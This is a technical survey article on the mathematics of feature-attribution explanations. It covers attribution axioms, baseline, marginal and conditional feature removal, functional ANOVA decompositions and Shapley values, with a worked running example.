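# The mathematics of post-hoc explanations and self-explaining models

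## Explanation methods as mathematical objects

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as a probability of default. Anyone with access to a large neural network can write out its formula, but the formula may have billions of terms and doesn't help a person understand why one application scored badly. Explanation methods reduce such a function to something small enough to read: a number for each part of the input, a short list of the parts that mattered, or a simpler function that behaves similarly. The field that studies these methods is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretable machine learning.

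Explanation methods fall into two families. A post-hoc method works on a finished model that was not designed to provide explanations. An intrinsic explanation is a quantity the model computes as a step in making its prediction. Both are mathematical objects, so one can ask under which assumptions two explanations agree and prove what a given method cannot reveal.

### Models, inputs and explanations

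Let f be a model with d features, and let x = (x1, ..., xd) be the input whose prediction we want to explain. A feature is one coordinate of the input, such as an applicant's age, a word or a pixel. The output f(x) is a real number. If a model returns several numbers, such as one probability per class, f(x) is the one being explained.

Many methods also need a baseline x′, a second input to compare with x. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by arguing that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, they take an all-black image as the natural baseline. Some methods use a distribution of reference inputs instead. The choice of value function, which defines the model's output when only some features count as present, matters as much as the choice of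 baseline.

An explanation method is then a map E that sends the triple (f, x, x′) to an explanation E(f, x, x′). *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) calls such maps statistics of functions, by analogy with the mean or the median, which are statistics of a probability distribution. The definition is deliberately wide and covers the popular explanation methods, but also the derivative of f and the error rate of f on new data. For a statistic to be an explanation in the everyday sense, Bordt and colleagues also require an interpretation, meaning a clear link to a question people actually have. For example, the nearest input that receives a different prediction has an interpretation because it answers the question of what would need to change.

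Explanations come in several shapes, which Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, put into common notation. Three of them matter most for the mathematics:

- A vector with one number per feature, the attribution. For a rejected loan it might give −0.3 to income and −0.1 to age.
- A subset S of the features, such as income and past arrears, with no weights attached.
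- A simpler model, for instance a linear formula that imitates f for applicants similar to this one.

These forms of explanation convert into one another to some extent. Keeping the largest entries of a vector gives a subset, and the coefficients of a linear model that approximates f form a vector. But a simpler model, unlike a bare list of numbers, makes predictions that one can check against those of f.

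### Post-hoc and intrinsic explanations

A post-hoc method takes f as given and does not change its predictions. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes the resulting explanation as a model of a model. This phrase usefully separates two kinds of error. The model can be wrong about the world while the explanation is right about the model, or the reverse.

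An intrinsic explanation e(x) is a step in computing the prediction, so that

f(x) = g(e(x))

for a simple function g that stays the same for every input. Without e there is no prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call this requirement nativeness: the variables that receive the attribution must be part of the computation that produces the output. A self-explaining model is one in which every prediction comes with such an e(x).

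Taken alone, the equation excludes nothing. Any model satisfies it with e = f and g the identity, and an ordinary neural network satisfies it with e(x) as the activations of its last hidden layer and g as the linear step that follows. The restrictions on e and g have to do the work. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a set of them for models of the form

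f(x) = g(θ1(x)h1(x), ..., θk(x)hk(x)).

Each hi(x) measures how strongly some concept is present, each θi(x) is its coefficient for this input, and the explanation is the list of pairs (hi(x), θi(x)). The function g must be a sum of one-variable functions, none of them decreasing. The coefficients must change slowly when the concepts change slowly. The hi must also be interpretable, and k must be small. These last two conditions are not mathematical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave them to the application, and other definitions make them depend on the user.

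According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), intrinsic methods restrict the class of functions that training can choose from, while post-hoc methods leave the class open and derive a separate explanation afterwards. This distinction fits linear models and small decision trees, but it fits self-explaining networks less well. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that a model f(x) = θ1(x)x1 + ... + θd(x)xd with unconstrained coefficients is nearly as powerful as any deep network, and no more interpretable. The form of the computation is therefore the better criterion for distinguishing intrinsic from post-hoc methods. An intrinsic explanation may still leave part of the model opaque. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) gives the example of concept bottleneck models, in which an opaque network e extracts human-readable concepts and a transparent classifier g uses them to make a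 prediction, so a reader can follow g but not e.

### Five properties of attributions

Most proofs about attributions start from a few properties that a method may or may not have. Here, φi(f, x, x′) denotes the number that a method assigns to feature i.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, φ1 + ... + φd = f(x) − f(x′).
- Dummy: if changing feature i never changes the output of f, whatever values the other features have, then φi(f, x, x′) = 0.
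- Symmetry: if exchanging the values of features i and j never changes the output of f, and if xi = xj and x′i = x′j, then φi = φj.
- Linearity in the model: φ(αf + βh, x, x′) = αφ(f, x, x′) + βφ(h, x, x′) for any two models f and h and any numbers α and β.
- Implementation invariance: if f(z) = h(z) for every input z, then φ(f, x, x′) = φ(h, x, x′), however differently the two programs compute their outputs.

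Sundararajan and colleagues brought these properties to deep networks from the economics of cost sharing, where f is the cost of a joint project and the attributions are the amounts each participant pays. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later restated the properties with exact domains in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

Implementation invariance requires an explanation method to give the same attributions to any two networks that agree on every input. A map defined on functions has this property automatically, but a method that reads the network's internal weights may not. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass the prediction backwards through the network layer by layer, can give different attributions to two such networks. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a fault, because chance in training may determine which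 of the two networks one gets. Intrinsic explanations lack the property by design. Two models that agree on every input can still reach their outputs through different quantities e(x), and an intrinsic explanation is meant to report that difference.

Such lists are attractive because sometimes only one method satisfies every property on them, as in Shapley's uniqueness theorem from game theory. Bordt and colleagues describe this as an argument by derivation, in which we first agree on what any good answer must satisfy and then show that only one formula does. The strength of the argument depends on how well justified the listed properties are. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) find completeness and dummy too restrictive and build their framework on linearity instead.

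Authors use "linear" in three incompatible senses. It can describe a model whose output is a weighted sum of its features. It can also describe a method, as in the list above, and such a method may still apply to a very non-linear model. Finally, it can describe an imitation of f that is linear in a mask, a string of zeros and ones recording which features are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write this third kind as φ0 + φ1z1 + ... + φdzd, where each zi is 0 or 1. It need not be linear in the feature values.

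"Sensitivity" is even more ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for two properties. Sensitivity (a) requires a feature to have a non-zero attribution whenever the input and baseline differ only in that feature and the predictions differ; completeness implies it. Sensitivity (b) is the dummy property, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau call just "sensitivity". Subhash and colleagues use the word for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so high sensitivity is usually a defect. In general mathematical usage, it often means the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a feature.

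### A linear model, where the two families meet

For the linear model f(x) = b + w1x1 + ... + wdxd, the intrinsic explanation is the vector of terms e(x) = (w1x1, ..., wdxd), and g adds these terms to the constant b.

Now suppose that someone applies a post-hoc method to the same f. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's results imply that completeness, dummy and linearity leave just one possible answer. The argument takes f apart. The constant b depends on no feature, so by dummy its attributions are all zero. The term wixi depends on feature i alone, so by dummy every other feature gets zero, and by completeness feature i gets the whole change, wi(xi − x′i). Linearity then allows one to add the pieces back together:

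φi(f, x, x′) = wi(xi − x′i).

With a baseline of zero, this is exactly e(x). Any other baseline shifts each entry by wᵢx′ᵢ, which does not depend on the input, so changing the constant in g corrects for it.

For example, let f(x1, x2) = 2 + 3x1 − x2 and consider the prediction f(1, 4) = 1. The intrinsic terms are (3, −4). A post-hoc method with the three properties also returns (3, −4) if the baseline is (0, 0). With baseline (1, 0) it returns (0, −4), because the first feature equals its reference value. The gradient, another common post-hoc explanation, is (3, −1). Its entries sum to 2, while the prediction minus the prediction at (0, 0) is −1, so it fails completeness and the argument does not apply to it. Even on a linear model, post-hoc and intrinsic explanations therefore coincide only when the method has the right properties and the baseline is suitable.

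### The running example

A single product term is enough to end the agreement. The function

F(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2,

explained at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), is small enough to work through by hand for every major method. Its values at the four corners are F(0, 0) = 0, F(1, 0) = 1, F(0, 1) = 0 and F(1, 1) = 3. A complete attribution must therefore sum to 3.

Linearity in the model lets us attribute the two terms of F, x1 and 2·x1·x2, separately and add the results. The first term is linear, and by the argument above its one unit goes to feature 1. The remaining two units come from the product, which is nonzero only when both features move from their baseline values. Such a joint effect is called an interaction, and the attributions of F differ by method largely because the methods handle this interaction differently. Some divide it between the features in different proportions, some count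 it more than once and so break completeness, and some report it separately.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this by applying Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, to the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature receives everything, since only that feature changes along the line. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

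The same holds for self-explaining models. A model could compute F as the sum of x1 and 2·x1·x2, or as the product of x1 and 1 + 2·x2. Both give the same output on every input, but a user would see different intermediate quantities.

### Why the methods need characterising

Researchers have proposed many explanation methods but have rarely defined formally what the methods should achieve. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods and only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was supposed to achieve. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 hand-checked cases. The 11% is therefore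 a rough figure, but the gap between 11% and 77% is too wide to be the result of misreading.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these tools directly. Feature attribution was the most common choice, at 70.6%, and respondents named 16 techniques of that type. Of those surveyed, 52.9% based their choice on ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% on rigorous research backing. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like the tools. Still, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

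The choice would matter less if the techniques gave similar answers. To test whether they do, Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six post-hoc methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024). Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, perturb the input and fit a simple model to the results, and the other four use gradients. The researchers drew on interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements in their own work, to design their measures of agreement. Because 24 of the 25 thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, the study mainly compared the rankings and signs of features.

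Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of the same neural network on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending with seven features. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, the share of the top 11 words that two methods placed at the same rank was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.8977 over patches of the image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. Because one figure is for patches and the other is for pixels, they do not show that perturbation methods agree more closely than gradient methods do.

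None of these numbers measures error, because nobody knew the right ranking. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. The first pair computes slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by feature values or by distances from a baseline. In the linear model above, at the point (1, 4), the first feature ranks highest by gradient (3, −1), but the second ranks highest by contribution (3, −4). Some of the measured disagreement therefore arises because the methods compute different quantities, and more data or computing time would not remove it.

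## What it means for a feature to be absent

To measure how much income contributed to an applicant's credit score, one would like to compare the score with the one the model would give without an income figure. Most models cannot produce that second score, because a function of ten inputs is undefined when given only nine. An attribution method therefore has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, and different definitions can lead to different attributions for the same model and input.

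A value function v defines what it means for a feature to be absent. For each subset S of the features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S count as present. When all features are present, v(S) is the prediction f(x). For every other subset, v(S) depends on the convention chosen for handling absent features.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features, and that three choices determine each method. The first is how the method removes features. The second is which model behaviour it studies, for instance a single prediction or the average error on a dataset. The third is how it summarises the results, since d features have 2^d subsets, too many to read individually. Four well-known methods fit the scheme as follows.

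| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour it studies | How it summarises influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Removes one feature or patch at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Averages over their marginal distribution | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Averages over their marginal distribution | Error on a dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
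| L2X | Trains a second model that accepts partial inputs | Gap between the full and the partial prediction | Selects a small, informative subset |

The Shapley value of a feature is the average amount it adds to v across all possible orderings of the features. A permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset and records how much worse the model performs.

The scheme helps identify why two methods disagree. Occlusion and KernelSHAP both explain a single prediction, so any disagreement between them must come from the removal rule, the summary or both. The choices are also independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to obtain more than 60 new methods.

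Under a proper removal rule, v(S) can depend only on the values of the features in S. Some popular rules violate this condition. Blurring an image leaves large objects such as mountains visible, so the "removed" pixels still influence the output. The tabular version of LIME replaces a category with a different one chosen at random, so the replacement depends on the value it should hide.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional removal

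Most of the theory concerns three rules. Let x_S be the input's values on S, let R be the remaining features, and let X be a random input from the data distribution.

- Baseline removal takes the absent features from a fixed reference input x′: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).
- Marginal removal averages over the values of the absent features in the data and ignores the present ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
- Conditional removal averages only over inputs that share the present values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

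Many authors call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold".

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates how the marginal and conditional rules use different rows of a dataset. Marginal removal keeps every row and overwrites the columns in S with the values of x. Conditional removal keeps only the rows that already have those values. Suppose the features include age and whether the person has a driving licence, and the input is a 14-year-old without one. Marginal removal of the licence feature combines age 14 with licence entries from the whole population, so it queries the model about 14-year-old licence holders. Conditional removal uses only actual 14-year-olds, none of whom has a licence.

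Conditional removal is harder to compute. When features are numerous or continuous, few or no rows match x_S exactly, so one has to estimate the conditional distribution, and errors in that estimate carry over into the explanation.

The table below shows two ways of removing features in the running example, F(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1). The second column uses baseline removal with (0, 0), which gives the four corner values from earlier. The third column uses marginal removal, with x1 and x2 independent and uniform on [0, 1].

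| Features present | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal, uniform on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 2 |
| {2} | 0 | 1.5 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 3 |

To compute the marginal entry for {2}, for example, we fix x2 at 1 and average over x1, which gives 1/2 + 2·(1/2)·1 = 1.5. Feature 2 adds nothing on its own under the baseline rule, which sets the absent x1 to zero, but it adds 0.5 under the marginal rule, where x1 averages one half.

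### From a value function to a decomposition

A value function also determines how much of the prediction belongs to each feature alone and how much to the pair. One starts from v(∅), the value with nothing present, and at each step subtracts what smaller sets already account for:

m(∅) = v(∅)

m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅)

m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

These numbers are the dividends of v. For larger sets the signs keep alternating, as in inclusion-exclusion. The general formula is m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|)·v(T), called the Möbius transform. Adding up the dividends of all subsets of T gives v(T) back.

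With the baseline (0, 0), the dividends of the running example are 0, 1, 0 and 2, and the two nonzero dividends are the values of the two terms in the formula for F. With marginal removal, the dividends are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The interaction falls from 2 to 0.5, although the model and the input are the same.

Repeating the calculation for every input turns the four dividends into four functions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that these functions are the terms of a functional decomposition that statisticians call functional ANOVA, for analysis of variance. The two rules decompose F as follows:

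Baseline: F = 0 + x1 + 0 + 2·x1·x2

Marginal: F = 1 + (2·x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1/2) + 2·(x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2)

Multiplying out the second line gives the first, so both are correct. There are infinitely many others. Any function of x1 alone is also a function of x1 and x2, so we can move part of the x1 term into the interaction term without changing the sum. The formula for F therefore doesn't determine how large the interaction term is.

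A removal rule picks one decomposition by imposing an extra condition. With baseline removal, a term is zero whenever one of its features equals its baseline value. With marginal removal and independent features, a term averages to zero over each of its features. This second condition makes the terms uncorrelated, so the variance of F is the sum of their variances, here 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/36 = 4/9. The interaction contributes 1/36, which is one sixteenth of the variance.

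### When the three rules agree

Fumagalli and colleagues give conditions under which the choice of rule makes no difference:

- If f is linear, marginal removal equals baseline removal with the mean input E[X] as the baseline, even when the features are dependent.
- If the features are independent, conditional removal equals marginal removal.
- If the features are independent and f is multilinear, all three rules agree, again with E[X] as the baseline. Multilinear means that f is a sum of products in which no feature appears with a power above one.

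Each proof takes one line. For a linear f, the average output depends on the absent features only through their averages. If the features are independent, fixing x_S doesn't change the distribution of the others. The average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages.

The running example is multilinear, so its marginal column must match baseline removal at (1/2, 1/2). The two do match, with F(1/2, 1/2) = 1, F(1, 1/2) = 2 and F(1/2, 1) = 1.5. A squared term would break the match because the average of x1² over [0, 1] is 1/3, while the square of the average is 1/4.

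These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Sarpong and Commey write that marginal and conditional removal agree only when the features are mutually independent. This claim is too strong, because the two rules agree on a constant model whatever the data look like.

Dependence causes trouble even for the simplest models. Fumagalli and colleagues take the linear function β1·x1 + β2·x2, with features that follow a joint normal distribution. If both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, their formulas reduce to these terms:

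| Term | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | β1·x1 | β1·x1 + ρ·β2·x1 |
| Feature 2 | β2·x2 | β2·x2 + ρ·β1·x2 |
| Interaction | 0 | −ρ·(β2·x1 + β1·x2) |

With β1 = β2 = 1, ρ = 0.5 and the input (1, 1), marginal removal gives 1 for each feature and 0 for their interaction, while conditional removal gives 1.5 for each feature and −1 for their interaction. Knowing that x1 = 1 raises the expected value of x2 from 0 to 0.5, so feature 1 receives credit for part of feature 2's contribution, and vice versa. The interaction term of −1 corrects this double counting. A user who sees this term might conclude that the model combines the features in a way that goes beyond addition, although it only adds them up.

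Some researchers have looked for a rule that accounts for dependence without this mixing. Conditional expectation projects f orthogonally onto the functions of x_S. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes value functions that use oblique projections onto the same functions instead.

### A feature with an exact copy

The hardest test is a feature that the model ignores but that duplicates one it uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take f(x1, x2) = x1, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal. At the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

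| Features present | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Someone who knows that x2 = 1 can infer that x1 = 1, so conditional removal gives an output of 1. Marginal removal instead averages the output over both values of x1. The resulting Shapley values are 0.25 for each feature under conditional removal, and 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2 under marginal removal.

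Janzing and colleagues resolve this apparent contradiction by distinguishing v from f. The Shapley value guarantees zero to a feature that never changes v. Here x2 changes v, although it never changes f, so it can receive a nonzero attribution. Conditional attribution therefore violates the dummy property when that property is defined in terms of f.

A second model, h(x1, x2) = x2, makes the same prediction as f on every input that can occur. For h, marginal removal gives all the credit to x2 instead of x1, while conditional removal still gives each feature 0.25. If f and h count as different models, marginal removal shows a real difference that conditional removal does not show. If they count as the same model, marginal removal gives that model two different explanations.

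### True to the model or true to the data

The two positions owe their usual names to Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal from two premises. The first is that the object to explain is a computer program, whose inputs cause its output whatever the causal relations between age, income and debt in the outside world. The second is that an input's influence is what happens when someone sets that input and leaves the others alone. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, this is an intervention rather than an observation. Observing that an applicant is 14 changes what one expects in the licence field, but typing 14 into the age field does not. The expected output after setting the inputs in S is therefore E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is marginal removal.

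This reverses the usual view of SHAP, the framework that includes KernelSHAP. Its inventors defined v by conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that v should be defined by the marginal expectations, so approximating the conditional ones more closely makes the explanations worse.

The main objection is that such interventions create inputs that never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows this with images of handwritten digits, where marginal removal splices pixels from different images into shapes that resemble no digit. Training does not constrain the model's output on such inputs, so an average over them may reveal little about how the model works in use. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values, makes the same objection.

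Frye and colleagues tested how much this matters on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features. For 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden 0 or 1. For the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, and they counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest Shapley values. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because splicing ordinary points together produced artificial outliers that distorted the averages. The error rate was far lower with conditional removal. The test assumes that the right explanation of an outlier is the one that describes how the data arose, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

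The argument for conditional removal has a second premise, that models with the same behaviour on the data should have the same explanation. This extends implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions only for models that agree on every possible input. Frye and colleagues motivate the stronger version with an example of discrimination. If one can recover a person's sex from the other features, one can rewrite any model that uses sex to infer it from those features instead. The predictions and the bias stay the same, but the marginal attribution for sex drops to zero.

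They ran a similar experiment on census data, training a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and then fine-tuning it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional explanations.

A defender of marginal removal can reply that the zero is correct, since changing the sex field alone no longer changes the output, and that the mistake is to read it as evidence of fairness. *Null importance* (2026) supports this reply with the general point that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function. But anyone who uses attributions to look for discrimination would need to know this, and a developer could exploit it to hide bias.

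Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove the second premise in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They measure the distance between two models by their average squared difference on the data. The models f and h above are at distance zero but have different marginal explanations, so under this measure marginal explanation is not a well-defined function of the model. In other cases it is well defined but unbounded, so a tiny change in predictions can produce a large change in attributions. Conditional explanations have neither problem. This matters to banks and others who retrain their models regularly, because a new version with almost the same predictions may have very different marginal explanations. Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest attributing to groups of dependent features. If the groups are independent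 of one another and each is treated as a single player, marginal and conditional explanations coincide.

Conditional removal is also true to the data in a precise sense. If f is the best possible predictor of an outcome Y, then v(S) is the best prediction of Y from the features in S alone, which depends on the data and not on f. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of ten features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten. Covert and colleagues make a related argument that the predictions for different subsets are consistent with one another, as the axioms of probability require, only under conditional removal.

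Conditional removal can assign importance to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional removal still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with the other features. An auditor looking for proxies of an excluded sensitive feature may want this, but it would mislead a patient who asks what the model used.

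Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the application, and they ran an experiment for each. In the first, they reset applicants' features to the population average one at a time, in order of their Shapley values. The marginal order reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than the conditional order. For a linear model this nearly follows from the algebra, because a feature's marginal Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is reset to its average. In the second experiment, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and conditional removal recovered more of the 40 by spreading the credit across the group. When a different form of regularisation spread the model's weights, marginal removal also reflected the correlations better.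 The training method can therefore provide some of the benefit of conditional removal.

### Replies since 2024

Rozenfeld argues that conditional removal confuses correlation with causation. For two features, the conditional Shapley value of x1 is the average of v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1, 2}) − v({2}). The first difference is the causal attribution if x1 causes x2, and the second is the attribution if x2 causes x1. The Shapley value therefore averages over two causal structures, and both may be wrong. This objection applies only if the user wants a causal answer, and not if they want to know how well x1 alone predicts the output.

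In a second paper, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) concedes that impossible inputs are a real problem for the marginal approach. The example is the model β0 + β1·x1 + β12·x1·x2, where x1 is normally distributed and x2 is 1 exactly when x1 is positive. For negative x1 the prediction is β0 + β1·x1, but the marginal Shapley value of x1 still contains the term β12·x1/4, which comes from inputs that cannot exist. A decision tree fitted to the same data extrapolates differently and yields different attributions.

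Rozenfeld's remedy is to average within each region of the data and then divide the difference between the regional averages according to a causal assumption. For example, x2 receives nothing if x1 determines x2, but receives the difference if x2 determines the sign of x1. On about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, the method considerably changed the attributions for driver age and claims record, which are strongly related, and left those for the other features almost unchanged.

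Practice remains divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as the standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for tree models, use marginal removal by default. An older variant of TreeSHAP is hard to classify. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of data points that took it. Fumagalli and colleagues class it as conditional, but in the drug survey Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the marginal ones.

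The data side now has better tools. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole dataset, which existing packages lacked. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2026) build the data side's premise into their definition of the problem by requiring that the data distribution support every explanation. Janzing and colleagues reject that premise, so including it in the definition doesn't answer their objection.

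Conditioning can also mislead someone who cares only about the data. Suppose x1 is a measurement equal to the outcome plus an error, and x2 is the error. On its own, x2 is unrelated to the outcome, but it becomes informative once x1 is known, so conditional removal gives it importance. *cc-Shapley* (2026) proposes intervening on the other features instead of conditioning on them. Setting x1 makes it independent of the error, so x2 receives no importance. Like Rozenfeld's remedy, the method needs causal knowledge that neither the model nor the dataset supplies.

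## Shapley values and interaction indices

Once a removal rule has fixed the value function v, the Shapley value summarizes v with one number per feature. Interaction indices keep a little more information about v by adding numbers for pairs or other small groups of features.

### The formula and the equal split

Written as a formula, the average amount that feature i adds to v when the features arrive in random order is

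φi = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!]·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here N is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two features have only two orderings, so each Shapley value is the average of two contributions. In the running example with baseline (0, 0), feature 1 adds 1 if it arrives first and 3 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 2. Feature 2 adds 0 or 2, so its Shapley value is 1. The attributions (2, 1) sum to 3, which equals F(1, 1) − F(0, 0). Under marginal removal with independent uniform features, feature 1 adds 1 or 1.5 and feature 2 adds 0.5 or 1. The attributions (1.25, 0.75) then sum to 2, which is the prediction of 3 minus the average prediction of 1.

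The formula has an equivalent form in terms of dividends, which Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend as the more intuitive one:

φi = Σ_{S ∋ i} m(S)/|S|

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set. Since v(T) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of T, the output gains m(S) when the last member of S arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. With baseline (0, 0), feature 1 gets its own dividend of 1 plus half of the joint dividend of 2, while feature 2 gets only the other half.

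### Shapley's uniqueness theorem

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to say what a cooperative game is worth to each player. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, lists the three axioms:

- Efficiency: if the value of every coalition depends only on which members of T it contains, the members of T together receive v(T). With T = N this is completeness. Leaving out a player who never changes v gives the dummy property for v.
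- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels their payoffs and does nothing else.
- Additivity: the payoffs in the game v + u are the payoffs in v plus those in u.

By the theorem, only the Shapley value satisfies all three. A game must have v(∅) = 0, so for explanations one first subtracts v(∅) from every value of v.

The proof in *The Shapley value*, lecture notes from LAMSADE, breaks the game into very simple ones. In the game u_T, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. In the game c·u_T, where c is any number, players outside T never change the value, so they get nothing. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, which must sum to c. The axioms therefore require each player in T to receive c/|T|.

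Every game is a sum of such games in exactly one way, with the dividends as coefficients. Additivity then fixes the payoffs for the whole game. The value function of the running example is u_{1} + 2·u_{1,2}, so the payoffs are (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The remaining step, checking that the averaging formula satisfies the axioms, is straightforward.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game v even if they hold only for sums and differences of v's subgames, which are the games that remain when some players drop out. Someone who wants to explain only one prediction therefore gains little by ignoring how a method treats other games. In the running example, the subgame with feature 1 alone is u_{1}, and subtracting it from v leaves 2·u_{1,2}. These are the two games the proof needs.

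### Do the premises suit explanations?

Before stating its axioms, Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (reissued online in 2009) assumes that players can transfer payoffs among themselves and that the function v represents the game adequately. The first assumption is harmless for a model with a single numerical output. The second is strong, because v records only whether a feature is present, not how much its value has changed.

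The symmetry axiom is the reason the Shapley value splits interaction effects equally between two features. In the product 2·x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0), neither feature has any effect without the other, and an equal split seems fair. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), again with a baseline of zero. Feature 1 alone produces 125, feature 2 alone produces 1, and the remaining 90 comes from both. The Shapley value gives each feature 45 of the 90, for attributions of 170 and 46, although feature 1 moved five times as far from the baseline as feature 2. Dividing the total of 216 in proportion to the inputs would give 180 and 36.

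Causal knowledge is another reason to split credit unequally. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry so that causes can be added before their effects. If x1 causes x2, we would use only the ordering with feature 1 first, and the running example would get (1, 2) instead of (2, 1). If x2 causes x1, it would get (3, 0).

Equal splitting also has a defence that doesn't assume symmetry. Roger Myerson proved that the Shapley value is the only complete attribution with balanced contributions, meaning that for any two features, removing either one changes the other's attribution by the same amount. In the running example, removing feature 2 lowers feature 1's attribution from 2 to 1, and removing feature 1 lowers feature 2's from 1 to 0.

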